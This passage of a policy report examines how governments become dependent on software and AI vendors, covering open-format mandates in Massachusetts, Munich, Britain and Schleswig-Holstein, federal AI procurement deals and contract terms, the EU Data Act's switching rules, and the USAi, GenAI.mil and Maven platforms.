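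Governments have tried before to escape dependence on a software company by requiring an open format. In September 2005, the IT division of Massachusetts told the state's executive agencies to save official documents in OpenDocument or PDF starting in January 2007. OpenDocument is an open format for text, spreadsheets and presentations, and Microsoft Office could not save files in it at the time. The rule covered roughly 50,000 computers. State officials estimated that moving to free office software would cost about $5 million, compared with about $50 million for upgrading to the next version of Microsoft Office.

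Most offices never switched from Microsoft Office. Disability groups objected that blind employees relied on screen readers that were built for Office and worked badly with the free alternatives. A state senate committee criticized the IT division in *Open Standards, Closed Government* (2006) for acting without an adequate cost study or enough consultation. Peter Quinn, the chief information officer behind the policy, had already resigned. The state turned to add-ons that let Office handle OpenDocument. In August 2007 it also accepted Microsoft's new format, Office Open XML, so agencies could satisfy the policy and keep buying Office.

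The Massachusetts mandate may have changed Microsoft more than it changed the state's own offices. Microsoft submitted Office Open XML to a standards body within months of the decision and added OpenDocument support to Office in 2009. Other governments were also pressing the company, so these changes can't be attributed to Massachusetts alone.

When Excel first supported OpenDocument, it could open spreadsheets made in other programs, but it often kept the last calculated numbers and discarded the formulas. The version of the standard that Microsoft implemented did not define how to write formulas, so each company could follow it and still produce files that others couldn't fully use.

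### Munich's move to Linux and back

Munich went much further and replaced the software itself. Its council voted in 2003 to move the city's computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, and adopt free office software. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, flew in to lobby the mayor and offered discounts. By 2013 nearly 15,000 computers ran the city's own version of Linux, more than the original target.

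The two estimates of the cost conflict, and neither came from a neutral source. In 2012 the city put the Linux project at about €23 million and a comparable Microsoft upgrade at about €34 million. Hewlett-Packard, in a study for Microsoft, estimated about €60 million for the Linux project and €17 million for staying with Microsoft. The city rejected HP's assumptions.

For about a decade, the mandate changed what Munich's offices used. But some departments kept Windows machines for specialist programs that ran on nothing else, and staff complained about old software and about exchanging files with people who used Word. A new mayor, who took office in 2014, openly criticised the project. Accenture, which the city hired to review its IT, blamed many of the problems on how the city organised it and suggested letting departments choose between the two systems. In November 2017 the council chose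 Windows for everyone instead, at a cost of about €50 million. After the 2020 election a new governing coalition promised to prefer open-source software again where it could.

Supporters of open source tend to blame the reversal on politics, while critics blame Linux, and both probably played a part. The specialist programs were an obstacle, but the city already ran Linux on 15,000 computers and had shown that it could do most of its work on them.

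### Britain's rule and Schleswig-Holstein's migration

The British government published its *Open Standards Principles* in 2012. In July 2014 it chose OpenDocument for editable files that officials share, and PDF or web pages for documents that people only read. Francis Maude, the minister in charge, had complained that the government had spent £200 million on Microsoft Office since 2010. He hoped a common format would bring in more suppliers. Microsoft replied that the benefit to citizens was unproven.

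Departments published plans for adopting the format, but most kept Microsoft Office, which by then could save OpenDocument files. The government enforced the rule mainly through its control over new technology spending, which has little effect on how officials save documents. Word and Excel files continued to appear on government websites. The rule made it easier for departments to choose other software but didn't require it. The policy is fairly easy to defend on those terms, but it didn't produce the shift Maude had hoped for.

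The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing the software as well as the format. In April 2024 its cabinet decided to move about 30,000 computers to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office that uses OpenDocument. By October 2025 the state had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software. In December 2025 it reported that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and spend €9 million on the migration that year.

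Those figures come from the ministry running the project. The email move caused delays and complaints, including from the courts, and the minister acknowledged mistakes. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, argued that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. The official figure counts installations and doesn't measure how well people work. Most of the remaining workplaces depended on specialist programs tied to Word or Excel, an obstacle similar to one Munich had met 15 years earlier.

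Staff changed their software only where the government replaced it, and a rule about file formats let them keep using what they had. The most persistent obstacles were things people had built around the old product or bought to work with it, such as specialist programs and screen readers. The migrations in Munich and Schleswig-Holstein also suggest that a government can move most ordinary office work to new software if it pays for the change and continues through several years of complaints.

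### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

If a government required every vendor to accept Open Responses, vendors would probably accept it but keep their best features in their own formats, leaving agencies to find out what was missing. Microsoft's early support for OpenDocument was similar, and Anthropic's compatibility layer already works much like this with OpenAI's older format. Agencies would build agents on the vendor's own features because those work better, and the agents would then be as hard to move as Munich's specialist programs.

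The comparison with document formats fails because no standard fixes how a model answers. A document format fixes how software represents a document, so switching word processors mostly puts the appearance of finished work at risk. If a clerk opens a letter in a different program, the margins may shift, but the words stay the same, and anyone can compare the two copies. If the clerk sends a request to a different model, the words themselves change, and there may be no correct version to compare them with. Switching models therefore affects the quality of all the work that follows.

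Documents also outlast the software that made them, which was the best argument for OpenDocument. A state needs to be able to read its own laws in 50 years, even if Microsoft no longer exists. A request to a model, by contrast, is over within minutes, and few people will want to send the same one again decades later. Its log may need to last, but logging conventions cover that.

A mandate can also lock in a format too early. If a government had required Chat Completions in 2024, when it was the obvious choice, its AI agents could not call tools on GPT-6 Astra today without an exemption or a translator. Office documents changed slowly enough for a format from 2005 to remain useful, but AI interfaces have changed within a year or two, partly because models began to reason at length and use tools.

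Supporters of standards can fairly reply that a common interface is useful even if it is imperfect and the models behind it differ. It lets a new vendor compete for an agency's work without the agency having to rewrite its applications first. Makers of software for running models on one's own machines, such as Ollama and vLLM, have also adopted Open Responses, so an agency can send the same requests to a model it hosts itself. That makes the self-hosted model a more practical backup and strengthens the agency's position when it negotiates with a vendor.

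A shared format also helps auditors, who can use one program to put the same 680 test questions to five vendors. Open Responses also recommends that a tool running on a vendor's servers return a record of how the model called it, whether it worked and what it produced. An auditor could then read those records in much the same form across vendors. But the auditor still needs permission to use the systems and read their logs, which a technical standard doesn't grant. The same request may also test models differently. Databricks halves the temperature setting for Claude and Gemini because their scale runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, but the same relative position on the two scales may not produce the same amount of randomness.

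The reply holds for competition and, with those limits, for audits. It supports a more modest policy than requiring one format everywhere. An agency could require its own applications to use a published format that at least two unrelated suppliers support, make developers record every feature that only one vendor offers, and review the choice of format every year or so. It should also test the requirement before it signs the contract by sending real work, including tool calls, through a second supplier, because a supplier can claim compatibility and still ignore many settings.

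## Contract terms and vendor lock-in

An agency can put a gateway in front of a model, or test a second supplier, only if its contracts let its own software call the models. Many subscriptions don't allow this. A vendor can sell an agency 10,000 seats in a chat product without accepting any requests from the agency's gateway, which leaves the agency very little middleware to own.

### What an owner has to buy

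OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating software prices for the whole federal government, sold this kind of subscription. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists OpenAI's first offer as ChatGPT Enterprise plus training. OpenAI sells API access separately, so an agency that took only this offer got OpenAI's chat page but no gateway where it could block prompts or send them to another vendor.

Even with API access, an agency needs its contract to specify who owns the logs, especially if a contractor runs the gateway. A March 2026 draft of GSA's contract terms for AI counted logs and metadata as government data, but excluded "performance metrics, token counts, and processing times" that reveal nothing about the government's use. An agency needs token counts to check its bill and processing times to notice a slow service, so it should ask for both by name or record them itself.

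The standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Most offices will never run into this, but an institution that wants to fine-tune a replacement on letters the old model drafted may need the old vendor's permission.

A customer usually can't take a fine-tuned model when it leaves a vendor, because the vendor would have to hand over its own weights along with the customer's adjustments. The customer can more realistically ask for the training examples, the settings and the test results. It needs the documents and their labels from a search index.

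A vendor's help with switching is most useful while the old model is still running. The contract can set the price of a few months of overlap, during which staff give both models the same work, and how long the vendor must keep the data available afterwards. A customer that asks for these terms after announcing it is leaving has little to offer in return.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The price after the first term matters as much as any of these rights. The best-documented American example predates the AI deals. In 2021, after a series of foreign cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help strengthen the government's defences. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year's free use of its advanced security tools, which normally came only with its G5 licence. Many federal employees had the G3 licence, and G5's retail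 price was nearly 60% higher.

Eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer described to ProPublica a plan to turn free users into paying ones. Microsoft's consultants worked inside the agencies, installing the tools and training staff. Salespeople advised departments to save money by dropping rival security products, which they called redundant. A vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would pay for G5 after the free period. According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, went on to pay when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023.

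Microsoft had earlier offered federal customers a free year of a tool for investigating attacks, but fewer took it up than the company wanted. Unlike the later offer, it did not include consultants. One former salesperson explained that customers often leave free software unused because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance. The zero price alone probably created little dependence, whereas free installation created much more and also removed the products customers might have gone back to.

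Microsoft replied that it had answered an urgent government request, that its prices were transparent and that nobody had to renew. Its head of federal security said customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Pentagon said it had tested several vendors' products, but wouldn't name them. Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and the most prominent source it named now works for a competitor.

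The renewals alone don't show that a customer was trapped, since satisfied customers renew too. But the Pentagon had refused to pay for G5 for years while it had other security tools, and began paying after Microsoft's staff had spent months installing the replacement. The attacks may have changed its mind about security, but going back would also have been expensive by then.

### From $1 to paying by the token

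In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could buy a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1, and soon afterwards Gemini for 47 cents. Bell (2025), in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, describes the price as $1 per agency, but GSA lists ChatGPT at $1 per user. A department with 50,000 staff would pay $1 or $50,000, depending on which is correct, and either is a tiny sum for a year of such a product. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform, filed a protest against the deals that same month.

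In April 2026, ProPublica compared AI vendors' offers to agencies with Microsoft's upgrades and advised agencies to be wary of freebies. xAI offered its Grok model for 42 cents, with what GSA (2025) called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features and higher limits. Microsoft is on GSA's list again, with a free first year of its Copilot assistant and 70% off the upgrade from G3 to G5.

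Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, made the fullest case against the prices, arguing that agencies might not be technically tied to one product but that their staff had formed habits around it. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted by FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Google's reseller told customers that they must renew at a per-user price but did not publish it. Anthropic's page gave only the date access would end. GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies can still choose among products and must follow the normal competition rules for each order.

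A little arithmetic shows how much leverage a vendor gains. A customer saves money by leaving only if

d × T > S

where d is the extra amount the vendor charges each year compared with a rival, T is the number of years the customer expects to stay with the rival, and S is the cost of switching. In the earlier illustration, replacing the model behind 120 workflows took 114 days of work. At an assumed $800 a day, S is $91,200. Over three years the vendor can charge up to $30,400 a year more than an equally good rival before the customer gains by moving. With automatic tests the job takes 60 days, S falls to $48,000 and the vendor's margin falls to $16,000 a year. The tests are therefore useful in a price negotiation even if the customer never switches.

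The renewals turned out better than Tillipman's warning suggests. OpenAI's new agreement, due to start on October 1, 2026, gives agencies 50% off token prices for 27 months. According to GSA, there is no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. Anthropic's 40% discount followed in October. Under these terms, an agency can try a rival without paying for unused seats. Per-token pricing also suits a gateway better than per-seat pricing, but a buyer should confirm that its order covers API calls, which GSA's announcement doesn't mention.

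Neither discount guarantees a price. Such discounts usually come off the vendor's list price, in which case the vendor can charge the agency more by raising that price. The increase from $1 is also considerable. At the token prices assumed earlier, summarising one long report cost 23 cents. Doing that every working day would cost about $57 a year, or $34 after a 40% discount. With the same discount, an agent that sends 50 requests of that size each working day would cost roughly $1,700 a year.

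An analyst at the research firm Forrester told customers that heavy users may account for most of the bill. According to FedScoop, the research firm Gartner complained that vendors don't clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens. A gateway's spending caps and token counts help with both problems, but they can't verify the charge for hidden reasoning tokens, so the customer needs a contractual right to have those tokens explained.

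Google has meanwhile extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently until February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). For several months, agencies can pay OpenAI and Anthropic by the token or use Gemini for almost nothing, which provides a rough test of Tillipman's argument. Agencies that stay with the paid products may do so out of habit or because those models do the work better. Usage figures from before and after October and a blind comparison of the models' answers would help distinguish between these explanations. GSA counts about $1.4 billion in savings from the AI deals, excluding the cost of leaving them.

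### The rules on paper

American agencies already have instructions about these terms in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal agencies on the president's behalf. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and renewals from the same date. It didn't cover the first $1 deals, which came a few weeks earlier. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as part of a national security system, so it wouldn't have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

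GSA has drafted a more detailed clause for its own contracts, which many other agencies use. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published on June 17, invited comments on the draft before any "future action", so the clause did not take effect on publication. GSA says its AI terms and conditions are part of the new OpenAI agreement, but it does not say which version.

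The EU Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. The table shows what each text requires. Its GSA column is based on the summary by Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

| Term | OMB memo | GSA draft clause | EU Data Act's switching rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's data | Banned for public or commercial models without the agency's consent | Banned | Not covered |
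| Notice of changes | Agencies "should consider" requiring it | 30 days for planned changes, 7 days after finding a decline | Not covered |
| Testing by the customer | Contract must allow it regularly | Government may keep its test questions secret | Not covered |
| Export | One of several possible protections | Open, machine-readable formats | Machine-readable formats |
| Weights and trade secrets | Agencies may seek rights to models made under the contract | Contractor keeps them | Provider keeps them |
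| Leaving | Agency and vendor plan the transfer | Vendor deletes the data and certifies it | At most two months' notice, then normally 30 days to move |

OMB's strongest wording concerns data. Contracts must "permanently prohibit" vendors from using agencies' non-public inputs and outputs to train models for other customers, unless the agency agrees. Contracts must also include terms that address lock-in, but the protections "can vary", so a modest promise to explain the price might be enough. Agencies are only "encouraged" to ask for the ability to return to an earlier version after a bad update.

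The memo also requires agencies to test with their own data, which "should not be accessible to the vendor". This is hard when the model runs on someone else's computers, because every test question has to reach the host. An agency can come close by mixing the test questions with ordinary requests and forbidding the host to keep them. It can comply fully only by running the test where the vendor has no access, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

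GSA's draft would require a vendor to give 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model and to let the agency use the successor alongside it for a trial period. Anthropic already promises customers at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI normally promises six months. In the illustration with 120 workflows, three people needed nearly eight weeks to replace a model, or four weeks with automatic tests, so 30 days is enough only if the agency has prepared such tests beforehand.

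A vendor would also have seven days to report a change that makes answers worse, less truthful or less safe. The period starts when someone identifies the change, so a company that doesn't look for such changes has nothing to report. Still, the rule would probably have obliged Anthropic to tell its government customers about the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, and a gateway can't force a vendor to disclose a change like that.

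### What the vendors object to

GSA received more than 75 comments by August. Many came from companies that stand between the government and the model's developer, and they mainly complained that the clause holds them responsible for things they don't control. BSA, a trade group for software companies, said most of the duties "except for data portability" concern measures only the developer can take. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

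The complaint is largely right about the facts. A company that runs a gateway can't stop a developer from retraining its model, and neither can an agency. But if GSA dropped those duties, nobody would owe the agency notice when the model changed. The draft tries to solve this by passing separate duties down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and by letting the main contractor rely on written assurances from them. Large developers may not sign, since many of them have no contract with the government and plenty of other customers.

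Nvidia's objection matters more to an agency that wants control. Nvidia argued that the clause would shut out open-weight models, because the company or research group that publishes the weights may never see government data or deal with the government, and so couldn't accept any duties. A clause meant to protect government data could then block the arrangement that protects it best, in which an agency runs open weights on its own machines. GSA could fix this by placing the data duties on whoever runs the model and asking only for published documentation from whoever trained it.

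Vendors also have a security argument against the draft's "eyes off" rules, which would stop their staff from reading government data. Human reviewers help them catch misuse. The contractors' coalition told GSA that its members can't prevent commercial AI providers from doing these reviews. The rules would conflict with AWS's existing terms, which make staff review a normal condition of using Claude Fable 5. An agency could do the reviewing itself if it has enough staff, or use Anthropic's scheme for searching records that the customer stores.

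The draft's rule on audit logs would require the vendor to track processing without capturing the government's text. After an incident, an agency without its own gateway might be surprised to find that nobody had kept the prompts. Stricter limits on the vendor's records therefore increase the agency's need to keep its own.

GSA has mostly conceded on trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would not have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, and that GSA would cap what they pay for decommissioning a system. Letson and colleagues add that source code and weights also stay private. The concession is sensible because an agency can test a model and move its own data without seeing the weights, but it allows a vendor to refuse to release a fine-tuned model.

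The effects on cost and features are harder to judge. CGP (2026), the comment from the contractors' coalition, objected that the clause still departs from normal commercial practice and that the phrase "processed by a LLM" could cover too many products. Companies warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts instead. Every special duty takes staff time, so vendors will try to raise prices to cover it, and some may withhold new features from government customers until they have checked them against the clause. A small agency that uses a chatbot for first drafts may reasonably prefer the ordinary product, but a month's warning of a new model is probably worth paying for when the system helps decide benefits claims.

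Tillipman (2026) concluded from the Pentagon's disputes over permitted uses that the more serious failure was the government's inability to secure adequate transparency and audit rights. Those rights do little for an agency that has nobody to run the tests. ProPublica reported in April that FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for the government, was working with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and that agencies often can't do thorough reviews themselves. A GSA spokesperson said the programme now had stronger oversight.

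### Europe's right to switch

The EU's Data Act gives customers the right to switch providers without having to negotiate for it. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must then let the customer complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to justify the delay. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for moving data out of a cloud ("egress fees"). They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, which can be much higher than the switching charges.

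The Act applies to "data processing services", which it defines as services that give on-demand network access to shared computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI models, and the European Commission proposed the Act in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A chat product or model API that runs in a vendor's cloud probably qualifies, but model weights on the customer's own machines don't. Services built mainly for one customer and not sold widely are exempt from several of the duties.

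Customers are also limited in what they can take. The right covers "input and output data, including metadata", which should include prompts, answers and probably the customer's usage records. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so the customer most likely can't take a fine-tuned model. Providers of raw computing power must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" with a new supplier, but providers of finished software only have to offer open interfaces and export the data. Most AI services will fall into the second group. Even if they didn't, a law could not easily require a rival's model to give equivalent answers.

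In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would lighten the duties for smaller providers and for services adapted to a particular customer, under contracts dated September 12, 2025 or earlier. It would keep the ban on switching charges.

### How rarely cloud customers leave

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year, according to an investigation that Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), finished in July 2025. The CMA used data from the main providers and evidence from their customers. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure.

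The CMA blamed technical differences between the clouds, the need to retrain staff, and egress fees. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds. It did not find that discounts for committed spending harmed competition. It recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under Britain's newer digital markets law. Both companies disputed its conclusions.

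A low switching rate can't prove lock-in by itself, because satisfied customers also stay, and a customer can move new work to a second cloud without leaving the first. The CMA's case is stronger because it also identified costs that would keep an unhappy customer from leaving. Its figures describe cloud services in general, and requests to a language model are much easier to redirect than a company's databases. But many institutions buy their models through the same cloud companies, so they may be unable to leave the company that hosts their models even if they can easily change models.

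Egress fees matter far less for AI than for most cloud work. The index of two million passages described earlier holds about 4 gigabytes of text and about 12 gigabytes of numbers, at 1,500 numbers per passage. At an assumed nine cents per gigabyte, moving all of it would cost the customer $1.44. Europe's ban on switching charges will therefore save that customer almost nothing, and the customer will still have to spend $91,200 on testing and repair.

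## Who runs the layer: government and contractor platforms

Many agencies don't have the engineers to write a gateway, run it and keep its tests up to date, so they use a layer that somebody else runs. Three large American platforms divide the work differently. GSA's staff wrote USAi for civilian agencies. The Pentagon's AI office runs GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that contains the vendors' own chat products. Palantir supplies and operates Maven, which US forces used to plan strikes in Iran.

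| | USAi | GenAI.mil | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes and runs it | GSA staff | The Pentagon's AI office, with chat products from Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI | Palantir, under the Pentagon's AI office |
| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Claude at first; ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026 |
| Usage records | GSA, and agency administrators through the console | The Pentagon has published totals | The Pentagon has published totals |
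| API | Yes | Yes, but one user reported frequent failures | Outside software can connect to Palantir's platform |
| Users | GSA's account gives no count | 1.7 million by August 2026 | More than 100,000 by September 2026 |
| Cost | Platform fee plus usage, after a free trial | Vendor contracts worth up to $200 million each | Contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |

### USAi, written by GSA's staff

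GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* describes how two fellows, a product manager and an engineer, worked on the chat page alongside the teams building the API and the console. They started with an early prototype, which the engineer stabilised and made more accessible to disabled staff. GSA planned a free six-month trial from August 2025, signed an agreement with each partner agency and gave each a separate environment.

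GSA can change this software without asking a vendor, but other agencies have to ask GSA, which is their supplier. One small agency told GSA that it could not have had these capabilities otherwise. That is a good argument for a shared service, but it also means the agency has nowhere obvious to go if GSA raises the price or removes a model. When GSA suspended Claude in February, every agency on the platform lost access at once. An agency with its own gateway and its own contract could at least have waited for legal advice before cutting off access.

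USAi's free trial is over. Its website had a notice that new rates would be announced "soon", and GSA staff have since described a platform fee plus the cost of usage. An agency can compare that fee with the cost of running an open-source gateway, as long as it includes the salaries of the people who would patch the gateway.

GSA has also said it aims to publish results from USAi. So far, its account of the platform's impact consists of three anonymous quotations from users, one of whom found work "leaner and quicker". The team drew on usage data, surveys and interviews to decide which features to build. GSA's account includes no example of anyone using that usage data to catch a bad model update or a case of misuse.

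### GenAI.mil, a portal with vendors' products inside

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. It added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million.

The average user has probably not used it much. In June the Department of War announced that more than 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. If that means 20 million, the average was about one prompt per person every two weeks. Even 90 million would be about two a week. Some people joined late and others may have tried it once, so regular users must have sent more than the average.

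In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people on a platform with over 1.2 million users, or about one for every 40 users. Stanley also reported more than 60,000 agents, while the June announcement referred to "hundreds of thousands". Either the number at least tripled within weeks or the two figures count different things. Neither figure measures how often the agents did their work correctly.

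In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, an unnamed official said the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Three vendors serve this purpose better than one, since the Pentagon can drop any of them and still have a chat service. But each vendor has its own way of saving work. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, offers projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots with saved instructions and files. Grok offers "playbooks" that store an office's working methods.

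An office using GenAI.mil might build 20 custom GPTs to fill in travel forms and answer contracting questions. Its staff can open Grok on the same portal, but they would probably have to rebuild all 20 there. GenAI.mil can therefore make the Pentagon less dependent on any single vendor while making each office more dependent on the product it chose. On USAi, by contrast, GSA's own chat page and standing instructions stay in place when an employee picks another model.

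OpenAI's product keeps the Pentagon's data within its own environment, and OpenAI does not train models on it. This does not settle whether OpenAI's staff may read prompts that a safety filter flags, which vendors' commercial terms often allow.

Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil offered API access and a way to build agents. In September an official complained that it had neither. Months earlier, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described both in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He had built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it could not email the brief or read files in the department's internal systems. The API often failed to connect with developers' tools.

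Most likely, the features existed but did too little for the official to count them, though access may also have differed between offices. An API that often fails is not much more useful than no API to anyone who wants to put an agency's own gateway in front of these models.

Other parts of the Pentagon had built or bought platforms before GenAI.mil. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The Army blocked it in April 2025 over security and data governance, and the Pentagon shut it down on December 31, about three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. One defence official thought NIPRGPT was more capable than the early version of its replacement. A department's ownership of its gateway doesn't protect staff from losing a platform, because the department itself can close it.

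DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army also has a separate workspace with more than 23 approved models. Overlapping platforms cost more and split the logs across systems, so an investigator may have to search several of them for one person's prompts. But an Army office that lost access to GenAI.mil might still be able to use the Army's workspace.

### Maven, supplied by Palantir

Besides passing questions to a language model, Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, time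 and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen.

Staff reach the language models through another Palantir product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). They use AIP to ask questions about documents they have uploaded, create assistants that can use the military's data, and build small programs without writing code. AIP passes the requests to whichever language model is available on that network. It therefore acts as a gateway, and also holds much of what users build around the model.

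It is not entirely clear who owns Maven. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" in which the data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. But the message was sent to announce wider licences, which a customer needs for software that someone else owns. The most natural reading is that the government owns the installation, the data and the connections, while Palantir owns the code.

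On that reading, the Pentagon could give its data to a competitor, but it would lose the software that makes the data useful in a war, and the competitor would have to rebuild that software.

### A new model and the same contractor

Maven used Claude as its language model when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. Palantir described its software as "model-agnostic", meaning it works with any vendor's model. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in March that its products would "probably be integrated with other LLMs". By September the Pentagon's Emil Michael was comparing users' experiences of ChatGPT and Grok in Maven. Palantir's claim was therefore broadly true, although removing Claude took months.

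During the same months, the military came to rely more heavily on Palantir. A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Each system the military retires leaves one fewer it could return to. Microsoft's free security upgrades had a similar effect when agencies dropped the rival products.

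In a March memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also moved Maven to Stanley's office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir, GovCon Wire reported. Permanent funding is sensible for a system that commanders use every day. Possible competitors can also infer from it that the Pentagon doesn't plan to look for another supplier soon.

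The Pentagon awarded some of Palantir's other work without competition. On August 4 Feinberg directed officials to pay for up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027 to help find delays in weapons production and maintenance. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* noted that the law allows such awards for reasons such as urgency or a single possible supplier, and that Feinberg's memo gave none of these reasons. About half of the $3.2 billion the federal government has committed to Palantir since 2024 came through no-bid contracts.

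The Pentagon said that such memos are "standard practice" and that other companies get them too, but it declined to name any when DefenseScoop asked for examples (*Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, 2026). The memo directs officials to find money, so contracting staff may still write the legal justification later.

The Army did give a reason for a smaller order, worth up to $10 million, that it awarded to Palantir in August 2025. According to the HigherGov contracts database, the Army believed only one company could supply the product. That may well have been correct. But the more software an agency builds on one company's platform, the more often that company will be the only possible supplier, and each award to it strengthens this effect.

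Most of the money also appears to go to the platform rather than the language models. Use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran war, according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At the prices assumed earlier, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that would cost between $100,000 and $500,000 a day, depending on the mix of input and output. A full year at that peak would cost between $37 million and $183 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. Secure computers cost more than commercial ones, but the average price per token would have to be at least eight times the $25 rate to account for the whole request.

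The 20 billion tokens also suggest that Palantir would be hard to replace. With 50,000 to 100,000 users, that is 200,000 to 400,000 tokens per user in a day. Breaking Defense puts the daily limit for a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code, at about 250,000. Most officers can't have been typing that much, so agents and automated workflows probably sent a large share of the text. Staff can keep the workflows they built on AIP when Palantir changes the model, though they may need to fix the prompts, but they would have to rebuild those workflows if Palantir left.

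Project Maven, the wider programme that produced the system, has lost an important supplier before. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. At that time the project was mostly about spotting objects in drone video. Replacing Palantir in 2026 would mean moving more than 100,000 people, during a conflict, off a system that connects intelligence to weapons.

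After the break with Anthropic, Michael said that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". The Pentagon has acted on that lesson for models but has not applied it to Palantir, whose position is in some ways stronger than Anthropic's ever was.

### The case for one integrated platform

The Pentagon has good reasons to want a single platform, and the strongest is the amount of manual work its staff did without one. Stanley described people moving target information by hand between eight or nine systems. Copying locations this way can also introduce errors. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled analysts spending about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

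In an Army exercise, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The hundredfold difference in staff is too large to dismiss, although an exercise is easier than a war and the comparison measures the cell's output more than its judgement.

The Army merged 75 contracts into one Palantir agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It expected faster deliveries and no more fees to middlemen, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025). A large customer can also negotiate a better price than 75 separate offices, at least on the first contract.

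A single platform could also improve oversight. A gateway logs the model's answer but not what an officer did next. Maven handles the target, the choice of weapon and the strike on one screen, so it could keep one record from the first detection to the result. An investigator would find that more useful than fragments from nine systems. The Pentagon has not published evidence that it uses Maven's records this way. It has disclosed that classified use rose 89% in a month and that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, but it declined to give specific examples of what the AI tools had produced.

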